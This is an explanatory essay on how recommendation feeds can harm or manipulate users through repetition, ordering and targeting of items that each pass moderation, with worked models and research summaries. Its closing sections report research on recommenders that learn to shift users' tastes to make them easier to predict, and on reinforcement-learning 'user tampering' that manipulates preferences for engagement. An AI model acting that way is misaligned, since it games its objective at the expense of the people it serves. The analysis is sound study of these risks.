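# How recommendation feeds can manipulate through sequence and targeting when every single item passes moderation

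## What does it mean for a feed to manipulate when no single item does?

A recommendation feed is a stream of posts or videos that software selects and orders separately for each user, such as TikTok's For You feed, YouTube's home page or the For You tab on X. Platforms police these feeds mostly through moderation, which means checking each post against published rules and removing or restricting those that break them. Moderation checks one post at a time, but a user sees a long run of posts in an order that probably nobody else sees. That run can have properties that no single post in it has. Researchers and campaigners have argued that some feeds harm or manipulate people through such properties, and have focused mainly on teenagers' feeds about dieting, body image and self-harm.

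People often confuse two complaints about feeds. The first is that a video that breaks the rules got past moderation, which more accurate moderation would fix. The second is that the videos are harmful in combination, even though the rules allow each one. More accurate moderation would not address this complaint, because moderation made no mistake. A distressing feed may well have both problems, so calling a feed harmful doesn't identify which one is responsible.

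### How a recommender builds a feed

The software that fills a feed is called a recommender system, or recommender. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), following an earlier account by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, divides a recommender's work into four stages: moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. Moderation determines which posts the other stages can use.

A large platform can hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time somebody opens the app. Candidate generation is a quick, rough process that picks out the ones that might suit this user, typically a few hundred to a few thousand according to *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022). In X's feed, according to the documentation published with its code (X, 2026), one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another turns every post into a list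 of the same kind, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It also adds recent posts from accounts the user follows.

Ranking then gives each candidate a score, which mostly reflects how likely the user is to engage with it. An engagement signal is any behaviour, such as a like or time spent watching, from which the recommender infers what to show next. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring rule from Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. With P for a predicted probability and T for the time the user will probably spend on the post, it comes to this:

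V = P(like) + 3·P(comment) + 10·P(share) + 4·T − 6·P(fake account) − 7·P(low-quality news) − 10·P(clickbait)

To illustrate the rule, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a weight-loss clip, a 2% chance of commenting and a 1% chance of sharing, and is expected to watch for 0.5 of the platform's time units. With no penalties, the clip scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 2.00 = 2.26. A cooking clip with a 20% chance of a like, the same chances of a comment and a share, and an expected viewing time of 0.3 units scores 0.20 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 1.20 = 1.56. The weight-loss clip ranks first, even though the user is twice as likely to like the cooking clip. Viewing time can also matter a good deal in practice. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation in which TikTok's feed adapted to how long a viewer stayed on a video, without any deliberate action by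 the viewer.

The penalty terms in the rule show that platforms do not rank on engagement alone. But every term, penalty or reward, describes a single post and one user's likely response to it. X deliberately scores posts separately. Its ranking model takes in the user's past behaviour but keeps the candidate posts from influencing one another, so a post gets the same score whichever others are under consideration. The company does this so that scores stay consistent and the system can store and reuse them.

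Re-ranking is the stage that compares posts with each other. X lowers the scores of further posts by an author who already appears in the selection, and TikTok generally avoids showing two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same soundtrack. Such rules do not by themselves stop a feed from repeating a theme, since thirty videos about dieting can come from thirty creators and use thirty songs. Stray and colleagues point out that diversity is a property of a set of items, while many recommenders score each item independently, and that scoring whole lists is more complicated and takes more computation.

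Finally, the app displays the feed and logs how the user responds. It adds those responses to the history that the recommender uses to make its next selection, so the process is a loop. People call a feed a "rabbit hole" when it narrows quickly towards one theme, and often towards more extreme versions of it.

### Where moderation sits

Moderation is usually described as the first step in building a feed. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) describes platforms removing rule-breaking items from the pool before looking for candidates. Some platforms also moderate later. X runs another filter after choosing posts to remove spam, violent material and other content, and TikTok may send a video back for human review once it has many views.

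According to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), automated tools examine each upload before it appears, using signals such as keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. If they find no violation, the post becomes available. If they find a possible one, they remove the post automatically when confidence is high or pass it to a human moderator. Item-level classifiers do much of this work. These are models that score a single post or video for harm or rule-breaking, without information about who the viewer is or what else they are shown.

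TikTok may remove a post that fails the check, restrict it to adults, or leave it up but make it ineligible for the For You feed, in which case people can still come across it elsewhere on the platform. TikTok's April 2024 guidelines apply this scheme to weight loss (TikTok, 2024). They prohibit posts that promote disordered eating or dangerous weight-loss behaviour, and they keep certain other posts on the subject away from minors and out of the For You feed.

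Each of these decisions is about a single item. Age restriction also depends on the viewer, but only on their date of birth. TikTok does examine patterns across many posts when it looks for bots or counts an account's violations towards a ban, but only patterns in what somebody posts, not in what they watch. If someone watches two hundred permitted videos on one theme, neither the viewer nor the people who made the videos have broken a rule.

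Wherever a platform draws its lines, some permitted material will be close in theme to what it prohibits. This adjacent content includes posts that judge body types without promoting an eating disorder. Platforms could ban more of it, but there are decent reasons not to. Two TikTok executives, Grover and Wang, write that experts routinely warn the company against shutting out people who talk about feeling low, because that can deepen isolation and stigma, and because seeing how others cope can help. But a video about recovery that is worth having on the platform may still be bad to watch forty times in an evening.

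### How harmless items can add up

The simplest way a feed can manipulate is through repetition. If a video of a woman talking about wanting to lose weight before her wedding appears once, between a football clip and a recipe, it is one person's story. But on another day, most of the videos a viewer sees might be about losing weight, each from a different person and each as mild as the wedding one. No speaker claims that everyone worries about their weight, but the viewer could easily come away thinking so, because people often judge how normal something is by how often they see it. The feed selected these videos partly because of what the viewer had watched before, so they are not a representative sample.

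TikTok and YouTube accept that this can happen. TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021) described some content as "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters", and gave extreme dieting, sadness and breakups as examples. In *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube*, Beser and Graham (2025) give much the same reasoning for YouTube's later limits on repeated recommendations of certain videos to teenagers. Both companies refer to expert advice, but they hedge with "may" or "could" and don't show how often the pattern does damage.

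The order of items can matter even when nothing repeats. Suppose two people watch the same two videos, one reporting a burglary on an ordinary street and the other reviewing home alarms. Someone who sees the review first gets some consumer advice, but someone who sees the burglary first watches the review while frightened, and may buy an alarm they would otherwise have thought unnecessary. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give a slower example, in which a recommender optimized for engagement steers someone into a long video series. The person keeps watching because of the hours already spent, and no longer out of interest. Any one episode would be harmless on its own, but its place in the series keeps the person watching.

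The remaining way a feed can manipulate is by showing an item to someone who is especially susceptible to it. TikTok's example is a breakup video that reaches a person whose relationship has just ended, and Axios' *TikTok tackles filter bubbles* (2021) mentions dog videos for someone whose dog has recently died. A single viewing may be enough to affect these people, while the same video would leave almost anyone else unaffected. Beser and Graham list get-rich-quick advice that exploits a young viewer's inexperience with finance among the material whose repetition YouTube limits for teenagers. Viewers who know more about finance, such as accountants, would ignore the same advice.

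The routes can also work together. A recommender might infer from how long someone lingers on sad videos that they respond to them, and then show them many more, some sadder than the last. It would then be hard to tell how much of any effect came from repetition, from order, and from the person's initial state.

### When influence counts as manipulation

Manipulation here means influence that bypasses someone's judgement or exploits a weakness in it, against their interests. The alarm sale fits if the buyer acted from fear instead of good reasons and is worse off for it. The dieting feed fits if the viewer mistakes a skewed selection for what people in general think and is harmed by acting on that mistake. A feed can be unpleasant or repetitive without being manipulative. Dog videos may hurt a grieving owner without distorting what the owner believes or decides, and someone training for a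 marathon who enjoys a day full of running videos has no apparent reason to complain.

This is a working definition, and philosophers have proposed stricter ones. Carroll and colleagues review the field and find no consensus. They sort the proposals by whether the influencer has an incentive, whether it has an intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. A well-known definition by Susser and others requires influence that is intentional and hidden. Baron requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to reach it.

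People dispute whether any of this can apply to an automated ranking system, mainly because it is unclear what it would mean for such a system to intend something. The working definition leaves out intention, so one can describe what a feed does to a person before deciding whether the manipulator is the recommender, the company or nobody.

Covertness is less of a puzzle. A creator who praises slimness does so in the open, and the viewer can agree or object. The selection is much harder to object to, since the app does not display the videos it passed over or tell the viewer that someone else's feed looks nothing like this one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that many AI systems may already count as covert simply because people do not understand how they work, though they add that covertness is difficult to measure. (Asking people whether a system has influenced them may prompt them to say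 yes.)

Judging items one at a time misses two forms of manipulation. Sequence-level manipulation is influence that comes from the repetition or order of items in a feed and is absent from each item alone. Targeting-level manipulation is influence that comes from delivering an item to a person especially susceptible to it. Carroll and colleagues make the related point that a recommender cannot get a user addicted in a single step, but a capable one that optimises over many steps could try to shift the user gradually.

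### Describing a whole feed

Studying either form requires a record of what a person saw. A trajectory is the full ordered record of what a platform showed one user across sessions, with timing and responses. Platforms can log trajectories, but outsiders have to reconstruct them. In a test-account audit, researchers run artificial accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform recommends. In a data donation study, real users hand over their viewing records.

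The most useful summary of a trajectory is often the exposure share, which is the fraction of one user's feed over a stated period that belongs to a given category. If 120 of the 200 videos a person sees in a day concern weight loss, their exposure share for weight loss that day is 60%. TikTok was considering something like this measure in 2021 when it worried that permitted videos on loneliness or weight loss could become the majority of what someone watches.

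Prevalence, by contrast, is the fraction of all views on a platform that fall on a given category. It equals the average of everyone's exposure shares, weighted by how much each person watches, so it can hide large differences between users. Suppose a platform has 1,000 users who each watch 100 videos a day, and 1,000 of those 100,000 views fall on dieting videos. The prevalence is 1% whether every user sees one dieting video or ten users see nothing else and the other 990 see none.

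Exposure share has a weakness too, because it ignores order and timing, which only the trajectory includes. For example, dieting videos may make up 30% of what two people see, but one person sees them scattered through the day and the other sees them all in a row at one in the morning.

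## Why can a classifier that judges one item at a time not see the problem?

Let x be a post and f(x) the score that an item-level classifier gives it, with higher scores for posts that are more harmful or more likely to break a rule. The platform removes or restricts any post that scores above a threshold. Let H(x1, x2, …, xT, u) be the harm a feed does to a person, which can depend on everything they saw. Here x1 to xT are the T posts in the order the person saw them, and u stands for the person, including their age, history and state of mind. Moderators have f but ultimately want to reduce H, so it matters how much they can learn about H from f.

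In one case it reveals everything. Suppose every view of a post does a fixed amount of harm, regardless of who is watching and what they watched before, and suppose f measures that amount correctly. Then

H = f(x1) + f(x2) + … + f(xT)

and removing the highest-scoring posts is a sensible way to reduce harm. If H doesn't have this form, the classifier can be right about every post while the platform is still wrong about the feed. How hard this is to fix depends on whether the harm comes from repetition, order or susceptibility.

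### Repetition, order and susceptibility

Repetition is the easiest to fix. Suppose someone can watch ten dieting videos in a day without ill effect, but not a hundred. The classifier scores the hundredth video as if it were the first, because it judges only the video itself. But the platform can count the dieting videos. Let c(x) be 1 for a dieting video and 0 for anything else. If the person saw videos x1, …, xT that day, then c(x1) + … + c(xT) is the number of dieting videos they saw, and dividing by T gives their exposure share. The count will be slightly off if some labels are wrong, but it still measures repetition, which the individual scores don't.

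This only works if the classifier has a label for dieting videos. If it only separates rule-breaking posts from permitted ones, it gives every permitted dieting video a 0, so the total for a hundred of them is also 0.

Counts, totals and averages of item scores are the same whether the burglary report comes before or after the home alarm review. If one order does more harm than the other, no formula that only adds up item scores can equal H. The platform could keep the scores in sequence, but a harm classifier would presumably give both videos a 0, so the two orders would still look the same. The platform would need richer labels, such as "frightening" and "sells protection", and would also need to know which orders are bad. Ten different videos can appear in 3,628,800 orders, which is too many to check one by one.

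Susceptibility is harder still to detect, because even a complete record of the sequence lacks information about the person watching. If two people watch the same videos in the same order, anything the platform computes from the videos alone will be the same for both, even though one may be unaffected and the other badly hurt.

*First, do no harm* (2026) simulates a user whose vulnerability rises gradually from 0 to 1, where 1 is the height of a mental health crisis, and tracks the top ten recommendations. With an ordinary recommender, about 10% of those items are harmful at every level of vulnerability. The constant rate isn't a finding about any real platform, since a recommender with no information about vulnerability could hardly respond to it. But it does show how a user in crisis can keep getting the same share of harmful items that they could shrug off when they were well.

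Some survey evidence suggests that people do differ this much. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) studied adolescents' experience of Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese video apps, and sorted respondents by how strongly they said harmful content affected them. About a third (33.1%) reported markedly stronger effects, especially on their emotions and values, and the rest reported little effect. These are self-reports, and some of the gap may come from differences in what the two groups had watched. The paper also found that many adolescents did not recognise harmful content as harmful, so some who reported little effect may have been mistaken.

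### What a perfect filter would leave

One might hope that these problems would mostly disappear if moderation removed every harmful item. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, examine a model in which it does. Their recommender never shows anything harmful. Harmful items exist only elsewhere on the internet, and at each step the user either picks something from the recommendations or goes looking on their own. The probability that the user ends up with a harmful item is

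P(harm) = (1 − P(accepts a recommendation)) × (appeal of harmful items ÷ appeal of all items)

where "appeal" is a score for how much this user is drawn to something. For example, if a user accepts recommendations 80% of the time and harmful items make up 5% of the total appeal, the probability of harm is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

If the user's tastes never change, the recommender's best policy is to show whatever the user is most likely to click, since this keeps them away from the harmful items. Chee and colleagues prove that adding a penalty for harm to the recommender's objective would not change this policy. But they also consider users whose tastes move a little towards whatever they have just chosen. Choosing a harmless item that resembles harmful ones can then make the harmful ones more appealing. If the harmful items' share of the total appeal rises from 5% to 20%, the probability of harm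 in the example rises to 4%, even though the recommender has never shown a harmful item.

To test this, Chee and colleagues used real film ratings to simulate how 100 users would respond to recommendations. They counted a film as harmful if its parental guide on IMDb, a film database, gave it the worst rating in any category. For science fiction, a recommender designed for fixed tastes led users to harmful films 5.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for one that allowed for changing tastes, which also got more clicks. The experiment shows that perfect filtering is not enough in principle if what people watch affects what they want to watch next. Because the simulated users reacted as the model assumed, it can't establish that this happens on TikTok or Instagram.

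### How an average can hide a concentrated feed

Platforms also measure harm across all their users, usually with prevalence. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, samples views to estimate the share that contain rule-breaking content. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) argued that prevalence "gives the best answer" to how safe the platform is. The company still publishes it, and its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put violent and graphic content at 0.15% to 0.16% of views on Facebook.

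Pinterest's version appears in full in Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. For each item j, let C be the number of views it received that day and let Y be 1 if it breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. Then

prevalence = (sum of C × Y over all items) ÷ (sum of C over all items)

The formula has a term for each item but none for the user. Suppose two platforms each have 1,000 users who watch 200 videos a day. On one, all users see the same number of dieting videos, while on the other, 50 users see far more than everyone else.

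| | Even exposure | Concentrated exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Dieting videos per user | 8 for everyone | 4 for 950 users, 84 for 50 users |
| Exposure share | 4% for everyone | 2% for 950 users, 42% for 50 users |
| Total views of dieting videos | 8,000 | 3,800 + 4,200 = 8,000 |
| Prevalence | 4% | 4% |
| Users who saw at least one | 100% | 100% |
| Part of all dieting views that went to the 50 heaviest viewers | 5% | 52.5% |

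Whether these platforms are equally harmful depends on H. They are if harm is proportional to the number of videos watched. If harm grows with the square of that number, the total is 1,000 × 8² = 64,000 units with even exposure and 950 × 4² + 50 × 84² = 368,000 with concentrated exposure, almost six times as much. But if the first few videos cause most of the harm, so that it grows with the square root, exposure that is spread evenly does about 20% more harm. We can't tell from prevalence which of these is right. Meta says openly that its own measure assumes impact is proportional to the number of views.

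Facebook (2019) compared the measure to sampling air for pollutants. The analogy works for a city where everyone breathes much the same air, but a personalised feed shows each user different items.

Splitting the average into groups doesn't necessarily help. Dobi and colleagues can break prevalence down by the part of the app, the viewer's country or the age of the content, but the 50 heavy viewers will only stand out if they happen to share one of these. They also discuss "user reach", the fraction of daily users who saw at least one violating item, but leave a full treatment to future work. In the example, reach is 100% on both platforms, so it wouldn't distinguish them either. The distribution of exposure shares would help, especially its top end. One approach they suggest for estimating reach, sampling users first and then views from each user, could also provide this distribution.

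Real exposure can be at least this lopsided. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, cite research in which 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election, and 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in late 2020. They recommend holding platforms accountable for what happens among the heaviest consumers. But they think most of these people went looking for the material, so lopsided exposure does not by itself show that the recommender caused it. These findings also concern politics, and teenagers watching videos about food and exercise may behave quite differently.

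The published figures also count only views of content that breaks the rules, so if every dieting video in the example were permitted, the official prevalence would be 0% on both platforms.

### Missing labels and missing context

A moderation system may pass a feed that harms someone because no rule or label covers the content, in which case a better item classifier would help. It would not help if the harm lies in the dose, the order or the recipient. One way to tell these cases apart is to consider how a careful expert would judge a single video, knowing nothing about the viewer or the rest of the feed. The platform lacks a label if the expert would object to the video on its own, and lacks context if the expert would object only after seeing the rest of the feed or learning who was watching.

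*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok's mental health recommendations, gives examples of labels that a classifier might lack. The largest groups of videos it classed as potentially harmful were self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", which roughly means insisting on cheerfulness when somebody is struggling. Videos about suicide and self-harm were somewhat less common. A classifier trained only to find suicide and self-harm would miss the larger groups, and the platform could fix that by adding two labels. Missing labels may also partly explain Meta's finding that its tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in an internal study.

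Adding labels wouldn't necessarily tell the platform what to do with the videos. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025), an audit of video platforms, found that most of the harmful content it encountered was of low severity, on every platform and for both of the ages it tested. The paper suggests that repeated exposure to mild material could desensitise young viewers. If so, a severity label would correctly mark each video as mild, and the platform would have to count them to notice a problem. (The audit recorded what appeared in the feeds and didn't measure desensitisation.)

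The US National Eating Disorders Association ran a chatbot called Tessa to support people with eating disorders. Tessa began to offer weight-loss advice in 2023, after the technology provider had replaced its pre-written answers with generative AI, as *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025) recounts. Much weight-loss advice is unremarkable in a general health magazine but can harm somebody with an eating disorder. An expert shown only the text, without knowing who would read it, might not have objected. The interviews in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describe a much more individual form of the problem, in which seemingly benign content became harmful to particular people because of what had happened to them.

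Platforms have tended to describe their failures as if context were never the problem. Facebook said people might see harmful content because it caught the post too late, was still reviewing it, reviewed it and made a mistake, or never detected it. All four reasons concern posts that moderation should have removed, so none of them covers a feed in which moderation got every decision right.

### The trajectory neglect argument

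In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) call the wider mistake trajectory neglect. They define it as underestimating harms that depend on a history of use, because people who assess safety concentrate on catastrophes, isolated outputs or identifiable incidents. Their main subject is AI assistants, but they draw lessons from social media. They point out that a feed determines which posts people see, how often and in what order, so checking that each post is acceptable doesn't establish that the feed as a whole is acceptable.

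If an assessor samples a thousand outputs and finds nothing wrong with any of them, that is good evidence about individual outputs but not about the safety of years of daily use, which the assessor didn't examine. Li and colleagues add that lengthening the sample doesn't help if the assessor still labels only the last item. Someone who reads a whole conversation but grades only the final answer has much the same problem as someone who sees only that answer.

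They give three reasons why assessors overlook such harms. First, a gradual change in someone's confidence or outlook leaves no evidence as obvious as a dangerous post, which an assessor can copy and inspect. Second, the harm is hard to attribute, because a person who becomes isolated while using a service may be isolated because of it or may have started using it because they were already isolated. Third, the harm is hard to measure, because researchers have to choose an outcome, a baseline and a period, and an average over many people can hide a group that is doing badly. Searching through subgroups until one looks bad doesn't solve this, because it can easily produce false results.

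Li and colleagues warn against distrusting a feed just because it is repetitive or personalised. Repetition also helps people learn and can provide support, and personalisation helps them find what they want. They argue that showing harm requires naming a specific bad outcome and examining whether it is connected to use of the service. They cite research in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. The same exposure share could therefore be good for one person and bad for another.

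This position paper presents no new data, and its argument is no broader than the formal one. It establishes that item-level checks leave a gap in the evidence, but only studies of people can show how much harm those checks miss.

### Would stricter rules be enough?

Someone might still think the answer is to ban more content, because a feed cannot repeat what the platform has removed. If the platform removed all dieting videos, nobody's exposure share could reach 42%, and the platform wouldn't need to study sequences or know anything about its users.

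This would work against repetition of that one theme, but because the rule depends only on x, it would remove the posts for everyone. In the concentrated example, a ban would eliminate the 4,200 views that went to the 50 heavy viewers, and also 3,800 views by people who saw four dieting videos a day. If four a day is harmless, nearly half of the eliminated views were harmless.

The rule would also have to cover more than dieting. An ordinary fitness video shows a lean person exercising and perhaps describes what they eat. It is useful to a runner but may set back someone recovering from an eating disorder. An item-level rule can only allow the video for both of them or remove it for both. In a qualitative study that Deccan Herald described in April 2026, participants said that fitness imagery, weight-loss posts and appearance-focused posts kept appearing in their feeds while they were trying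 to recover. Some felt this had set them back, though the study could not establish that it had.

The same participants followed recovery accounts to manage their mental health. A person can hardly explain how they got better without mentioning the illness, so recovery stories share much of their subject matter with the posts that platforms most want to remove. A classifier set to catch more of those posts will tend to catch more recovery stories too. *Eating disorders and social media*, a guide from the UK charity Beat, describes positive content as a way for people with eating disorders to find community and as an aid to recovery. Losing that content would harm some of the people the stricter rules were meant to protect.

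A platform can soften the rule by keeping a post out of the feed while leaving it available elsewhere, as TikTok does with some content. This is less drastic, but it still applies to every user's feed, and people who don't know that recovery accounts exist are unlikely to search for them. It also doesn't help much when the harm depends on the order of videos or the viewer's susceptibility. To protect people from every video that might hurt somebody at the wrong moment, the platform would have to restrict breakup stories, home alarm reviews and dog videos.

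Other proposals treat the same post differently for different users. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) argues against outright bans on sensitive content and would let people opt out of it, for example by avoiding films in which an animal dies. The browser extension in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* alters the parts of a post that match a user's filters, for instance by obscuring them, and leaves the post unchanged for everyone else. Both approaches rely on users to say what they want to avoid, which is a great improvement for people who know what upsets them. It would do less for the many adolescents in *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* who regarded harmful videos as normal entertainment, since they would have had no reason to set a filter.

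## How does a recommender come to build such sequences, and is that manipulation?

A recommender that ranks by expected engagement can show a teenager forty dieting videos in an evening without anyone at the platform deciding that it should. This can happen through ordinary use, beginning with one video that the teenager was slightly slow to swipe away.

### From a pause to a pattern

Short-video apps depend heavily on small signals like this. People mostly swipe through whatever appears, so the app has to learn their interests largely from their reactions to videos it chose itself (Sukiennik, Li and Gao, *Uncovering the Deep Filter Bubble*, 2024). Watch time has replaced the click as the main signal (Xu, Yi and colleagues, *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, 2026). Every video produces some watch time, because it starts playing automatically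 and repeats until the user swipes. On the Chinese platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026), a typical user receives about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more.

A recommender matches videos to users with lists of numbers called embeddings. Real embeddings are long and their numbers have no simple meaning, but this example uses only two numbers, the first for dieting and the second for cooking. The score for a match is the product of the two first numbers plus the product of the two second numbers. A user at (0.4, 0.6) scores 0.42 with a dieting video at (0.9, 0.1), 0.46 with a body-focused fitness video at (0.7, 0.3) and 0.58 with a cooking video at (0.1, 0.9), so the cooking video ranks first.

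The user then pauses on the dieting video, and the system moves their numbers 30% of the way towards it, to (0.55, 0.45). The scores become 0.54, 0.52 and 0.46. Cooking now ranks last, below the fitness video, even though the user has never watched a fitness video.

So the next batch contains more dieting and fitness videos, which give the user more chances to pause, and each pause moves their numbers further in the same direction. Cooking videos appear less often, so the system collects less evidence about whether the user still likes them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), an early account of this problem, argued that training models on behaviour shaped by earlier recommendations makes users act more alike, and that some users lose more from this than others.

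### The same pause for different reasons

Watch time records how long somebody stayed but not why. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, so the system has no basis for treating them differently, even though an article on federal politics will probably suit only Alice.

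The mistake is trivial in Bob's case, but it matters more with a video in which somebody describes feeling hopeless. One viewer might watch for twenty seconds because they feel the same way, another because they want to know how the speaker got better, and a third because they have never heard anyone talk like that. The recommender records the same twenty seconds for each, although more such videos could hurt the first viewer, help the second and bore the third.

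Later behaviour may partly reveal why someone is watching. A curious viewer will probably lose interest and start swiping, which the system will record. Distress and help-seeking are harder to tell apart, since both can keep someone watching for weeks. A viewer could also search for something or press a "not interested" button, but people in distress may do neither. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical change to what the system records would easily remove the gap between a person's behaviour and their reasons for it.

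### A toy model of amplification

The following model shows how quickly the loop could narrow a feed. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any platform's algorithm. Dieting videos start at 5% of a user's feed, and the user watches them for 1.5 times as long as other videos, say 15 seconds instead of 10. At each update the recommender multiplies the odds of a dieting video, meaning its share divided by the share of everything else, by 1.5. After n updates,

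share ÷ (1 − share) = 1.5ⁿ × (0.05 ÷ 0.95)

The odds start at about 0.053, rise to 0.40 (a share of about 29%) after five updates, and reach 3.0 (about 75%) after ten.

The user might not notice at first, because the first update adds only about two percentage points, while the sixth adds about nine. The user's preference for dieting videos is mild, and it stays the same as their share of the feed grows from 5% to 75%. A saturated feed therefore doesn't prove that the user has an obsession, or that the recommender created one.

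The model doesn't specify how long ten updates would take, and it assumes that dieting videos hold the user's attention just as well when they fill most of the feed. With enough updates, the share of dieting videos would also approach 100%, which real feeds don't usually reach.

### What stops the share reaching 100%, or zero

One reason is exploration, which means showing people videos outside their apparent interests to see whether they like them. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends variety when a system is unsure what a user wants, partly because variety improves learning. We can add exploration to the toy model by letting the rule control four-fifths of the feed and filling the rest with random videos, 5% of which are about dieting.

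| Updates | 1.5 times the watch time, no exploration | 1.5 times the watch time, one-fifth random | Half the watch time, one-fifth random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 3% |
| 5 | 29% | 24% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 75% | 61% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 96% | 78% | 1.0% |

The share of dieting videos now levels off at 81% for the user who likes them, and at 1% for a user who tries to avoid them and watches them half as long as other videos. At 400 videos a day, the second user still sees four about dieting, so exploration also helps explain why swiping away rarely gets rid of a subject.

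Avoidance doesn't work completely for two other reasons. A video can match a different interest, so someone who enjoys exercise but dislikes diet talk may get a clip containing both. The system also has little evidence to go on once a subject becomes rare. Luo and colleagues describe an "inaction zone", in which a recommender gets too few informative reactions to a category to justify showing it more or less often.

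Diversity rules can lower the maximum share of a feed that one topic can fill. A rule could limit dieting videos to three in every ten, however long the user watched them, provided the platform could recognise the category.

Boredom may also limit how far a theme's share rises. Xu and colleagues fitted an economic model of addiction to two sets of short-video records. They estimated that watching more makes people keener to watch at first, for an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset and 4.9 in the other, before fatigue sets in. Their "addiction" is a statistical pattern that people who are simply enjoying a session could also produce. The fatigue they estimated is with videos in general. If viewers tire of a single theme in the same way, the 1.5 in the toy model would fall, and once it reached 1 the share would stop rising.

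Records from real users suggest a less dramatic process than the toy model. Sukiennik and colleagues followed 400,000 people for a year after they joined a Chinese short-video app. People watched a narrower range of broad topics towards the end of the year, but not of subtopics, so someone might watch videos on fewer topics but about more kinds of game. The proportion of users in a "filter bubble" stayed roughly constant, but the study counted people as in a bubble if they saw fewer categories than the median user that week, which would keep the proportion near half however much viewing narrowed. The data also excluded videos that people skipped immediately. Average narrowing could be modest even if a few feeds became extreme.

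### A live test of the loop

Luo and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence that a small change can have lasting effects. In 2022, the platform they studied wanted people to stop watching late at night, so 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen group of users, the platform raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped for each user once one reminder had appeared in their feed.

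The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Late-night use in the treated group was 14.75% higher than in the control group during the campaign, even though only 18% of the treated group received a reminder. It was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Recommendations also shifted toward games, anime and sport and away from news and books, and the shift lasted.

Luo and colleagues favor the explanation that some users liked celebrity videos more than the recommender had estimated, and that the reminders revealed this. The recommender then showed them more celebrity videos and more of what their fans tend to watch. If so, the videos reminding people to put their phones down in effect tested whether they enjoyed entertainment.

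Random assignment makes it fairly safe to conclude that the campaign increased use. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers used the recommender's output to infer what it had learned. Treated users also watched more at night, and if night-time feeds differ from daytime ones, that could explain some of the change in recommendations. The changes were small, too. Games, which had one of the largest increases, rose from about 3.9% of recommendations to about 4.1%. The experiment supports the idea of a feedback loop that continues after its trigger ends, but it doesn't show a feed narrowing to one theme.

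### Following tastes and changing them

The recommender in the toy model only follows the user's tastes, but real tastes may shift with exposure. In the model by Chee and colleagues, users drift towards whatever they have just chosen. Suppose five updates at a ratio of 1.5 made the user keener on dieting content, so that the ratio rose to 2 for the next five. The dieting share would then reach 93% instead of 75%. The recommender would have changed the user's tastes, but only as a side effect of giving them what they already watched.

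A recommender that learned to change people's tastes because it gained from doing so would be more worrying. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines how this could happen without anyone intending it. A system that is scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the algorithm doesn't respond to it.

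The researchers began with very simple tests, including one in which a deliberately poor prediction now would make a later prediction easier. Models almost never learned to do this under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of the best. With large populations, the models often learned to do it. Copies that had made their own later predictions easier scored better, so the procedure kept them, even though no copy had been trained to plan ahead.

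Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing someone an article always increased their interest in its topic. People became more likely to return if they liked what they saw and less likely if they didn't. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate and also made users' interests change faster and further. Only recommenders with an accuracy above 60% showed this extra shift. The simulation shows that a different training method can make a system exploit changing tastes more, even when its stated goal stays the same. It can't show that news recommendations change people, because the researchers built that effect into it.

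A company that tries several versions of its recommender and keeps the one with the best retention is doing something similar to population-based training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could push a system towards long-term manipulation in this way, even if each version optimises only for the short term.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans studied recommenders that use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward over many steps. They use the term "user tampering" for cases where such a recommender manipulates people's opinions or preferences to get more engagement later.

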